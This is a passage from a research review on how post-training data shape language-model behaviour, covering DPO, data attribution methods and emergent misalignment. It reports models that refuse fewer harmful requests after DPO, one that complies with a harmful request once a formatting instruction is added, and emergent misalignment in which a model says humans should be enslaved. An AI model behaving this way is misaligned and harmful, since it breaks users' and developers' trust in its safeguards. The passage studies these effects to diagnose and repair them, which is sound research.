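Bhalla and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and DPO made all of them refuse fewer harmful requests. The largest was trained on the preference data of Tulu 3, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, and the others on Dolci. In one case, a user asked for help with a thriller in which a character illegally converts a handgun to fire automatically. The model refused before DPO and tried to comply afterwards. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general decline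 in refusing.

According to Goodfire, a model trained on the repaired data refuses the handgun request again, and repair keeps most of the benefit of DPO for general performance. The paper tested several kinds of repair. Filtering removes the offending pairs before training. Reward shaping keeps them but changes the reward to

$$r' = r - \lambda s,$$

where $s$ measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign encourages a concept instead. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

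Filtering tests the cause better than reward shaping does, because it only removes preference pairs. Reward shaping can make a model refuse more than its data would teach it to, so it could restore refusals even if something other than those pairs had weakened them. There is strong evidence that DPO on these datasets weakened refusals, but weaker evidence that the particular pairs were responsible, because filtering gave less consistent results than reward shaping.

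Other habits were harder to remove. After DPO on Dolci, a model invented more web links when users asked for help with sensitive problems, and it praised nonsensical theories about physics. Bhalla and colleagues' best repairs reduced both habits on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

They also found that Dolci's preference labels favour questionable fan fiction. In one cluster of pairs, the prompts ask for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answer describes this in vivid detail, while the rejected answer politely declines. Filtering such stories out of the preference data did not fully stop DPO from making the model more willing to write them. The supervised fine-tuning data contained a much larger cluster of similar stories, so DPO may have amplified a habit the model had already learned.

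### Correct answers that taught a wrong rule

Accurate fine-tuning examples can still teach a model something false. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies habits that models pick up because developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each with its own purpose. If the prompts in one chunk share an incidental feature, the model may learn to respond to that feature.

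Tulu 3's fine-tuning data include about 11,000 prompts meant to teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer says he did not. The trained model also denies true claims of the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

In the terms of total survey error, the problem with these 250 examples is one of representation, because the data have too few questions of the same form about real inventions. Every answer is right, so there is no measurement error, and checking the labels one by one would not reveal the problem.

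Murray and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining the model with different numbers of each kind of example. Using fewer questions about false inventions, or adding questions about true ones, made the model less likely to deny true claims. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. This is good evidence about fine-tuning, though the retraining did not include the full reinforcement learning that would normally follow.

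A tool called TURF traced several other habits to training data. A language model first describes each training prompt and answer in short phrases. Given an odd answer from the trained model, TURF finds the 1,000 training answers that most resemble its odd feature and counts the features their prompts share. For instance, Tulu 3 sometimes writes code when a user merely uses formal words. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Tulu 3 also sometimes says that its developer made other companies' models, probably because of 220 prompts about its identity among 940,000 training examples.

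These counts show only a correlation, but some of the habits are easy to trigger on purpose. In one of Tulu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts use LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. Most answers in that dataset use mathematical software that Tulu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to test questions without changing their meaning, fake uses of the software became 50% more common in Tulu 3's answers, and the model's accuracy fell. A test of a disposition can go wrong in the same way if its prompts happen to resemble one part of the training data.

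Chunks can also affect one another. Leaving out the rest of the dataset about pushing back lowered the rate at which Tulu 3 denied true inventions. Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that the datasets interact, but we would also expect a lower rate if their effects added up.

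## Whether pretraining or post-training sets a disposition

Murray and colleagues traced Tulu 3's odd habits to its post-training data. But Tice and colleagues changed a model's choices by adding documents during pretraining, and much of the difference survived post-training. Studies that compare the two phases reach conclusions that seem to conflict. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) concludes that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) concludes that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that models' political stances already match their training data before post-training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026)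 found that the same opinions produced different preferences when the training methods and their order changed.

Much of the conflict disappears once one looks at what each study varied:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and colleagues | Base model, fine-tuning data, random seed | Whether the base model or the fine-tuning data matters more |
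| Bhatia and colleagues | Fine-tuning data, preference data, training method | When stances change after pretraining |
| Ceron and colleagues | Nothing (they measured existing data and models) | Whether stances in data and models go together |
| Liu and colleagues | Mix of opinions, training methods and their order | How post-training turns mixed opinions into a preference |

### Swapping base models and fine-tuning data

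A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational choice, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers to versions designed to trigger each bias. To test anchoring, they asked the model to choose an allocation level, with and without first asking whether it would be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no systematic bias.

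They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. Each resulting model has a list of 32 scores, and the question is which models have similar lists:

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.014 |
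| Fine-tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.028 |
| Base model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.104 |

The base model clearly matters more than the fine-tuning data, but grouping models by base still gives a silhouette score of only 0.104, where 1 means perfectly separate groups and around 0 means overlapping ones. Models with the same base are only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, so the choice of base leaves a lot of variation unexplained.

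The biases also depended on fine-tuning. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and −0.32 after it, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Skipping fine-tuning would therefore have avoided nearly all of this bias. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. The base model seems to determine the direction in which fine-tuning pushes the bias, so the result reflects an interaction between the two phases rather than pretraining alone.

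The effect attributed to "pretraining" may also reflect size or architecture, because OLMo and T5 differ in both as well as in data, and no comparison in the study isolates the pretraining data. The researchers also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and might bias the results towards the base model. LoRA is a less likely explanation, though, because the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned without it.

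### Following stances through post-training

Bhatia and colleagues repeatedly tested four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families during post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

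Fine-tuning changed the stances quickly. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and the rise was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The datasets differ in the same way, with 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones supportive. Both runs started from the same base model, so the fine-tuning data clearly affected its stances.

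Preference optimisation on two standard datasets changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the change as "minimal to no value drift", which understates some of their figures. One method, SimPO, raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. Most changes were smaller, and a good explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style, so the contrast contains little information about values.

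To test this explanation, the researchers had a model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. With the supporting answers labelled as preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. SimPO, which largely stops updating the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin, raised it by 15 points. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, had no effect, though the model's values shifted more when the penalty was weaker. Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's values when the preferred and rejected answers express different values.

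Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes a similar result for much larger models. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released versions. The fine-tuned and released versions behaved similarly on tests of refusals, cheating at programming tasks and ethical dilemmas. The later phases of training seem to add little to these dispositions, at least directly. Reinforcement learning could still have had an indirect effect if earlier models trained with it wrote some of the fine-tuning answers.

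Neither study compares fine-tuning with pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues expressly leave pretraining aside, and when they say that fine-tuning sets values, they are comparing it with later training phases. The Gemini models in the comparison had all been pretrained.

### Why a correlation across topics does not identify a cause

Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from the training data of Olmo 3 and two other models and used a language model to label which ones support or oppose each of eight policies, such as a larger welfare state. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the data's stance on it is $(S-O)/(S+O)$. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in many wordings.

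Across the eight policies, the Olmo 3 base model's stances correlated at 0.91 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.98) with those in the late pretraining data. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's stances correlated at 0.96 (0.80 to 0.99) with those in the fine-tuning data. With only eight points, these intervals are too wide to show that the match became closer. Base models also answer less consistently, which tends to lower their correlations.

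The main problem is that the pretraining datasets resemble each other, with an average correlation of 0.96. Suppose a model's stances have a correlation of 0.91 with its own data, and those data have a correlation of 0.96 with another dataset. The model's correlation with the other dataset must then be at least

$$0.91\times0.96-\sqrt{(1-0.91^2)(1-0.96^2)}\approx 0.76,$$

even if it never trained on any of it. A high correlation therefore cannot identify which dataset the stances came from.

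The eight policies are also less independent than they look. Every dataset contained 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. If a model favoured the left-wing side of every issue, its stances would correlate strongly with those in all the datasets, wherever it got that tendency. The correlation would also be just as high if the model's stances were twice or half as strong as those in the data, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

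Ceron and colleagues rightly call their result associative, not causal. It shows that the base model already leaned the same way as the post-trained model, although two of the base model's eight stances were not statistically significant. Post-training was therefore not needed to produce the direction of the lean. Finding out whether the pretraining data produced it would require changing those data and retraining the model.

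### Eleven mixtures and five training paths

Liu and colleagues changed the data, but only in post-training. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for Democrats and Republicans.

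Half of the questions went into training, each in 25 rewordings. The eleven training mixtures used the same prompts and differed only in the share of answers from each of the two groups, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The other half of the questions tested whether a preference carried over to questions outside the training data.

The researchers trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters along five paths. One path used only supervised fine-tuning, and the other four followed it with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers scoring above the average for their prompt. Here an answer scored well if it matched an opinion drawn at random from the mixture. All phases before the last used balanced data.

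Let $p$ be the share of Democratic answers in the data, and let $n_D$ and $n_R$ be the numbers of questions on which the model gives the Democratic and the Republican answer. The agreement and amplification scores are

$$\text{Agr}=\frac{n_D}{n_D+n_R},\qquad \text{Amp}=\begin{cases}\text{Agr}-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\text{Agr} & \text{if } p<0.5.\end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the model gives the Democratic answer to 84 of 100 questions, the Republican answer to 14 and some other answer to 2. Its agreement is 84/98, or 86%, so the amplification is 16 points.

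Averaged over the mixtures from 10% to 90%, amplification would be +25 points for a model that always sided with the majority, 0 for one that matched the mixture, and −25 for one that stayed neutral whatever the data. The averages across the three models and three pairs of groups were:

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15 | −5 |
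| Fine-tuning, DPO | +17 | −7 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | +13 | −9 |

On covered questions, amplification was positive in 44 of 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups. It was weakest in the two paths that end in GRPO. Changing the random seed typically moved agreement by 1 to 8 points, so the difference between the top two rows could be due to the seed. On questions outside the training data, the models moved towards the majority by less than expected from the mixture.

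Part of this pattern follows from the training objectives. Supervised fine-tuning has the lowest loss when the model matches the training mixture by giving the Democratic answer with probability $p$. But Liu and colleagues scored only the most probable answer, so a model that learned a 70–30 split for every question would score as 100% Democratic, even though sampling would produce the Democratic answer only 70% of the time. They therefore repeated the analysis with full answer distributions. Amplification persisted but was smaller, especially for fine-tuning alone.

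That check compares the model with the groups' real survey answers, which are often close together. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans chose one of two options, a model that chose it 70% of the time would count as completely Democratic. So fine-tuning alone may have mostly reproduced the mixture.

DPO really does make answers more one-sided. If a share $p$ of the pairs prefer the Democratic answer, the DPO loss is lowest when

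$$\beta\,\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the log-odds of the Democratic answer over the Republican one. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. With a 70% mixture, $\Delta$ is about 8.5, which multiplies the odds by nearly 5,000. Training stops long before that point, but it pushes in that direction.

GRPO would also favour the majority answer every time if it ran to its optimum. But its training signal weakens as answers become more alike, because eight identical answers receive identical scores and none is above average. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO leaves the model so confident that its answers vary little in a later round of GRPO, which may be why using DPO before GRPO amplifies least.

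When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement roughly matched the mixture, so they still learned a preference but did not amplify it.

A more serious problem with calling these results value preferences is that reversing the order of the options, while still numbering them from 1 upwards, usually reversed the effect. A model trained on mostly Democratic answers could then look Republican. Much of what the models learned seems to have been which number to give. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how training methods treat mixed examples, but weaker evidence about values. The study by Bhatia and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because its models answered in free text.

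### Removing an existing preference

The order of phases matters most when a model already has a preference. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on a different mixture of party opinions, so that their agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. They then tried to bring each copy back to equal agreement with both parties by varying the data in a final phase.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning always made the models neutral with a roughly balanced mixture, between 40% and 60% Democratic. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they started, because when $p$ is 50% in the formula above, the loss is lowest at a $\Delta$ of 0. Balanced pairs therefore train the model to keep its old odds. If those odds were 1,000 to 1 in favour of the Republican answer, it would take about 67% Democratic preferences to make them even. In the experiment,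 the most Republican model became neutral at 70%.

GRPO could not neutralise that model even when the reward always favoured the Democratic answer. If all eight sampled answers are Republican, they all score zero, so there is no difference in reward for the model to learn from.

Training paths that included both DPO and GRPO failed most often to reach equal agreement. In tests on all three base models, 17 of 33 starting models never reached it when GRPO came last, and 10 of 33 never did when DPO came last. But Liu and colleagues used the original mixture in every phase before the last, so these models had been through two rounds of one-sided training instead of one. That could partly explain why they failed more often.

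A developer who wants to undo a preference might therefore do better with more supervised fine-tuning than with balanced preference data. Fine-tuning followed by DPO and GRPO amplified preferences the least but kept the most of the old preference, so a training sequence that amplifies a preference only a little isn't necessarily easy to correct.

### Models with the same leaning and different histories

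Two models that lean the same way can differ in how easily that leaning changes. Liu and colleagues tried five ways of pushing 297 versions of Llama towards the opposing group's answers. The table gives the share of answers that switched for three of these, in models that ended up leaning Democratic after two phases:

| Leaning after the first phase | Prompt that orders the opposing answer | Halving the last phase's change to the weights | Further training on 40 opposing answers |
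|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The models that started out Republican were the hardest to move with a prompt and easiest to move by changing their weights. Halving undoes part of the training phase that made them Democratic, so its effect is unsurprising. Their resistance to prompts is harder to explain. A first phase of one-sided data may teach a model to give one firm answer to each question, whereas balanced data may teach it contradictory answers.

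These groups are only roughly matched. "Democratic" covers any agreement above 60%, so some of the difference in stability may come from differences in the final scores. But in the other two base models, prompts again had different effects after neutral and one-sided histories, and changing the weights again had a greater effect when a later phase had changed the first preference. A test of the finished model's opinions would not detect these differences in stability.

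### Transfer through ordinary tasks

A preference can also pass from one model to another through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Liu and colleagues paired versions of Llama that leaned towards opposite groups and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, which covered working out what a word refers to, general knowledge, and school mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. The training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

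The measure of transfer is the difference in agreement between students of opposite teachers. The teachers differed by 63 points on covered questions. Their students differed by 1.5 points for a Qwen model, 3.6 for a smaller Llama and 5.6 for an OLMo model. The average difference between students was positive for every path, task, student model and pair of groups, so the effect seems real, but it is 2% to 9% of the teachers' difference.

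Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models in their experiments with number lists, but here the Qwen and OLMo students had a Llama teacher. A simpler explanation for some of the transfer is that opinion training changed which option numbers the teachers favoured. On the word-reference test, the teachers' share of "1" answers ranged from 13% to 95%. Transfer also occurred on the other two tests, which had lettered options or free-form answers, so numbering can't be the whole explanation. Testing the students with the options in reverse order would help show how much of the remaining transfer concerns opinions.

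### How the results fit together

The fine-tuning datasets in these studies differ in how much they cover the disposition being studied. WildChat and Alpaca contain answers on immigration and similar topics, and those answers lean in different directions, so it makes sense that training on them changed the models' stances. Tulu-2 and Flan teach general instruction following and were not designed to teach anchoring or belief bias, so the base model can have more influence on these biases.

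Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, provide more direct evidence about coverage. They started from a Llama model trained on synthetic documents about compassion late in pretraining. The model scored 32 percentage points higher on English questions about the treatment of animals when further trained on coding data than when further trained on general helpfulness data. General helpfulness data probably overlaps with moral questions more than coding data does.

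The answer also depends on whether one measures where a disposition appears or how strong it is. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tests when 29 base models and their released versions give way to a user's stated opinion. The questions on which a released model gave way were almost unrelated to those on which its base model did. The overall amount of giving way rose in some models and fell in others, with a median change of 0.11. In this case, post-training determined where the disposition appeared but did not consistently strengthen it.

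*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models already distinguish between kinds of moral language internally, and that post-training selectively changes these distinctions. The distinctions in a base model aren't necessarily dispositions yet, because a model can tell fairness from loyalty without favouring either.

Different habits in the same model can have different sources. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts and varied which model had written the answers. The resulting model often doubted that the year was really 2026 when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but mostly did not when trained on Olmo's original answers, so this habit came from the answers. Its tendency to express distress when repeatedly told it was wrong fell when the prompts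 changed, regardless of which model wrote the answers.

About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about the year, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. An investigator who only tried deleting examples would have wrongly concluded that these examples didn't cause the confusion.

None of these studies measures how much pretraining data contribute to an opinion users see after post-training. Liu and colleagues could not score their base models because the models chose the first option on at least 95% of the questions. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) comes closer by changing the final part of pretraining. That change affected how readily post-training changed refusals, but apparent effects on sycophancy and other values reversed or disappeared when the scoring method changed.

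A company could learn more by pretraining two models that differ only in the share of documents opposing rent control. It would then fine-tune one copy of each model on data that cover housing policy and another copy on data that don't. By running each of the four combinations with several seeds and having the models answer in free text, it could see whether the difference from pretraining survives fine-tuning, and whether it survives only when the fine-tuning data don't cover rent control.

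## Attributing behaviour to training examples

An experiment can test a decision the company already suspects of causing a behaviour. Training data attribution starts from the behaviour of the finished model instead, and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. An investigator can then look for the decisions that put the most influential examples into the data.

### The influence function

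The influence function, a method from statistics, estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $N$ examples. At that minimum, the gradients of the examples' losses cancel out. If example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, the parameters have to move until everything cancels again:

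$$\frac1N\sum_{j}\nabla\ell(z_j,\theta)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta)=0.$$

Differentiating this at $\varepsilon=0$ gives the movement per unit of extra weight,

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, or curvature, of the average loss. If $\phi(\theta)$ measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of an answer that sides with landlords, the influence of $z$ on it is

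$$I(z)=-\nabla\phi(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta).$$

The gradient of the example's loss gives the direction in which the example pulls on the parameters. The inverse curvature converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions that the other examples constrain only weakly. The gradient of the behaviour then converts the change in the parameters into a change in behaviour. Each example starts with a weight of $1/N$, so removing $z$ should change $\phi$ by about $-I(z)/N$.

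Suppose a model has a single parameter, $\theta$, which is its opposition to rent control on a scale from 0 to 10. It trains on five texts whose opposition scores are 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10, and its loss on a text with score $s$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-s)^2$. The average loss is lowest when $\theta$ equals the average score, 5, and its curvature is 1. If the behaviour is $\theta$ itself, its gradient is also 1. The text that scores 10 has a gradient of 5 − 10 = −5, so its influence is 5, and removing it should change $\theta$ by −5/5 = −1. The other four texts average 3.75, so the actual change is −1.25. The estimate is too small because the formula is meant for tiny changes in weight, and removing one text out of five is a much bigger change. With 1,000 texts, the error would be about 0.1%.

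For a language model, $H$ is too large to calculate in full, so researchers approximate it. The simplest approximation ignores curvature and compares gradients directly. K-FAC is more accurate and approximates each layer's curvature with smaller matrices. The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum, which is rarely the case for language models. The standard fixes for this problem change what the score estimates.

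Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the scores find the right data anyway. They trained small models on a corpus, then trained others on the same corpus without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or linked the two halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For test items that only the full model got right, they checked what share of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set. With the best approximation, the share was up to 86% for patterns like "there are few cars", but at most 35% for facts and only 30% for reflexives like "himself", which a plain word-matching search found every time.

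Many of the misses were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Reading the top-ranked examples may therefore not reveal why they mattered.

### Retraining on subsets and comparing activations

A more direct method is to retrain the model many times on different subsets of the data. One can leave out a single example each time, or use random subsets and fit a regression that predicts the behaviour from which examples were present. This measures the actual effect of removing examples, but it requires a great many models, and differences between random seeds can easily hide the effect of one example. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes leave-one-out retraining and Shapley values as requiring a prohibitive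 amount of compute even for small models. Researchers therefore mostly use retraining to test the rankings produced by methods that need less compute. Those tests do not all agree. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that word matching does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

Activation-based methods need neither retraining nor gradients. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes text. Researchers look for a direction $v$ in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, for example by comparing the activations for malicious answers with those for ordinary ones. A method called Vector Filter scores a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$ by how far its activation $a$ points in that direction:

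$$v^\top a(x,y).$$

Projection Difference first subtracts the activation for $y'$, the answer the model would already give:

$$v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big].$$

The subtraction makes sense because a model learns little from an example if it already answers that way. But neither score estimates how the model would behave if it had not been trained on the example.

Concept Influence combines a trait direction with the influence function. An ordinary influence function usually measures the behaviour by the loss on one test answer, so it may pick out training examples that share the answer's incidental words. Kowal and colleagues replace that loss with the activation along $v$, $f_v(x,\theta)=v^\top a(x,\theta)$, which gives

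$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta).$$

In one example, a model gives violent advice about revenge and also mentions identity verification, privacy and speech laws. The ordinary influence function linked this answer to training examples about legal terms and tax relief. Concept Influence linked it to examples about crime, historical oppression and conspiracy theories.

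Kowal and colleagues show that the two activation-based scores are rough approximations of Concept Influence. Ignoring the curvature and how the parameters connect the test prompt to the training example reduces Concept Influence to something close to Projection Difference. Dropping the model's own answer as well leaves Vector Filter. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the curvature calculation.

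The methods rank examples differently, and scores that use a trait direction are generally more similar to one another than to ordinary influence scores. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want. An investigator should therefore choose the method before seeing the results, or report results from several.

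### Tests on emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues, who named it in 2025, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and the model then said in conversations unrelated to code that humans should be enslaved. Kaplan's models, which became more self-interested after training on harmful medical advice, look like another case. Emergent misalignment is convenient for testing attribution methods because researchers know which training examples are harmful.

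Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained insecure code, bad medical advice, abnormal opinions or mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, retrained the model, and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the ratings, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The activation-based methods were competitive when the training topic resembled the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics dataset.

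Another experiment used real fine-tuning data, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised a benchmark score for conversation from 38 to 67 and the evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil rating of 0.8. This result is useful to developers, but it is weaker evidence about which examples raised the rating, because the rating tended to rise with the amount of data and this model trained on 95% less.

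A harder test is to rank examples that are all harmful. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then removed 20% of the examples in different ways and retrained with 12 combinations of starting values and data order each time:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
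|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful by a safety classifier | about 45% |
| 20% rated least harmful by the classifier | about 47% |

The influence scores contain information that the safety classifier's ratings lack, but removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered the rate by only 5 points. This is probably because the examples are redundant. A random 5% of them made the model slightly more misaligned than the full dataset did, so the remaining 80% could easily produce most of the effect.

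Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by influence score and trained on one group at a time. The misalignment rate was about 20 points above the random baseline for the top group and about 20 points below it for the bottom group. Part of this difference may come from how well models learn the narrow task from each group, since models trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad career advice less often, slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%.

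The scores did not transfer well to other models. Rankings from two runs of the same model with different seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for the other two topics. A company therefore can't safely reuse influence scores someone else computed for a different model, even if both models trained on the same examples.

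### A harmful habit from preference data

In those experiments, researchers made the data harmful on purpose. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), traced a behaviour that nobody had introduced deliberately. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the request on its own, but complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the user added a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

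The researchers collected 150 prompts with this pattern. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the compliant answer, then averaged the differences into a single direction. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely the difference matched that direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complies with a crude or harmful request and the rejected answer refuses it.

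They then changed the preference data, repeated DPO, and tested the models on 120 prompts from real users:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Switch the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from the four worst source models | 84% |

The 63% figure is the best evidence about the cause, because the change that produced it only removes pairs. Switching the labels also adds 30,000 examples of refusing, which might suppress the habit regardless of what caused it. The switch also slightly lowered the model's mathematics score.

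The 84% is not directly comparable with the other figures. Twenty models wrote the answers, and each pair contains answers by two of them. If all twenty were equally common, about 37% of pairs would include at least one answer from the four worst models, whereas 30,000 pairs are only 8% of the data. Each ranking method also selected a different set of four models, so the result does not identify four particular models as the cause.

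With 30,000 pairs removed, the activation-based ranking worked better than a gradient-based one or a language model that rated the answers for toxicity. Once the researchers had found the direction, the activation-based ranking cost about \$30, compared with \$320 and \$500 for the alternatives. But both alternatives did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Xiao and Aranguri's result fits the later finding that DPO on Dolci and Tulu 3 data weakened refusals.

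### Web documents that resemble a trait

An example can strongly activate a trait direction without teaching the trait. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that become stronger when harmful fine-tuning makes a model misaligned. Some of these features correspond to personas, such as an assistant that has thrown off its restrictions. When they amplified one feature in a Gemma 3 model fine-tuned only on harmless examples, 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

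If such personas exist before fine-tuning, the model presumably learned them in pretraining. Vetter and colleagues therefore ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated the features. The top documents included descriptions of villains, stories of domination and much sarcastic opinion writing. They then turned 1,000 of the top documents into answers to matching prompts, keeping the content and tone, and fine-tuned the models on these answers. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, from a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

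Next, they had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and less than 10% of its answers were incoherent. With answers inspired by random documents, the misalignment rate was 4.0%. The content of the attributed documents therefore mattered, but only after a language model had turned it into answers an assistant might give.

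The web documents may still have helped to form the personas. The experiment that failed fine-tuned a finished chatbot to recite a page about a villain, which is very different from pretraining a model on that page. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that a direct test, adding or removing such documents during pretraining, was beyond their budget. They also used a public corpus in place of the models' own pretraining data, which the developers have not published, so the models may never have seen those pages.

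### When removal works no better than chance

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a July 2026 report on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee tried to remove more ordinary habits and mostly failed. They fine-tuned the Olmo 3 base model on about 25,000 of its own post-training examples and chose seven habits that seemed to appear during fine-tuning. These included using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests. For each habit, they ranked the examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

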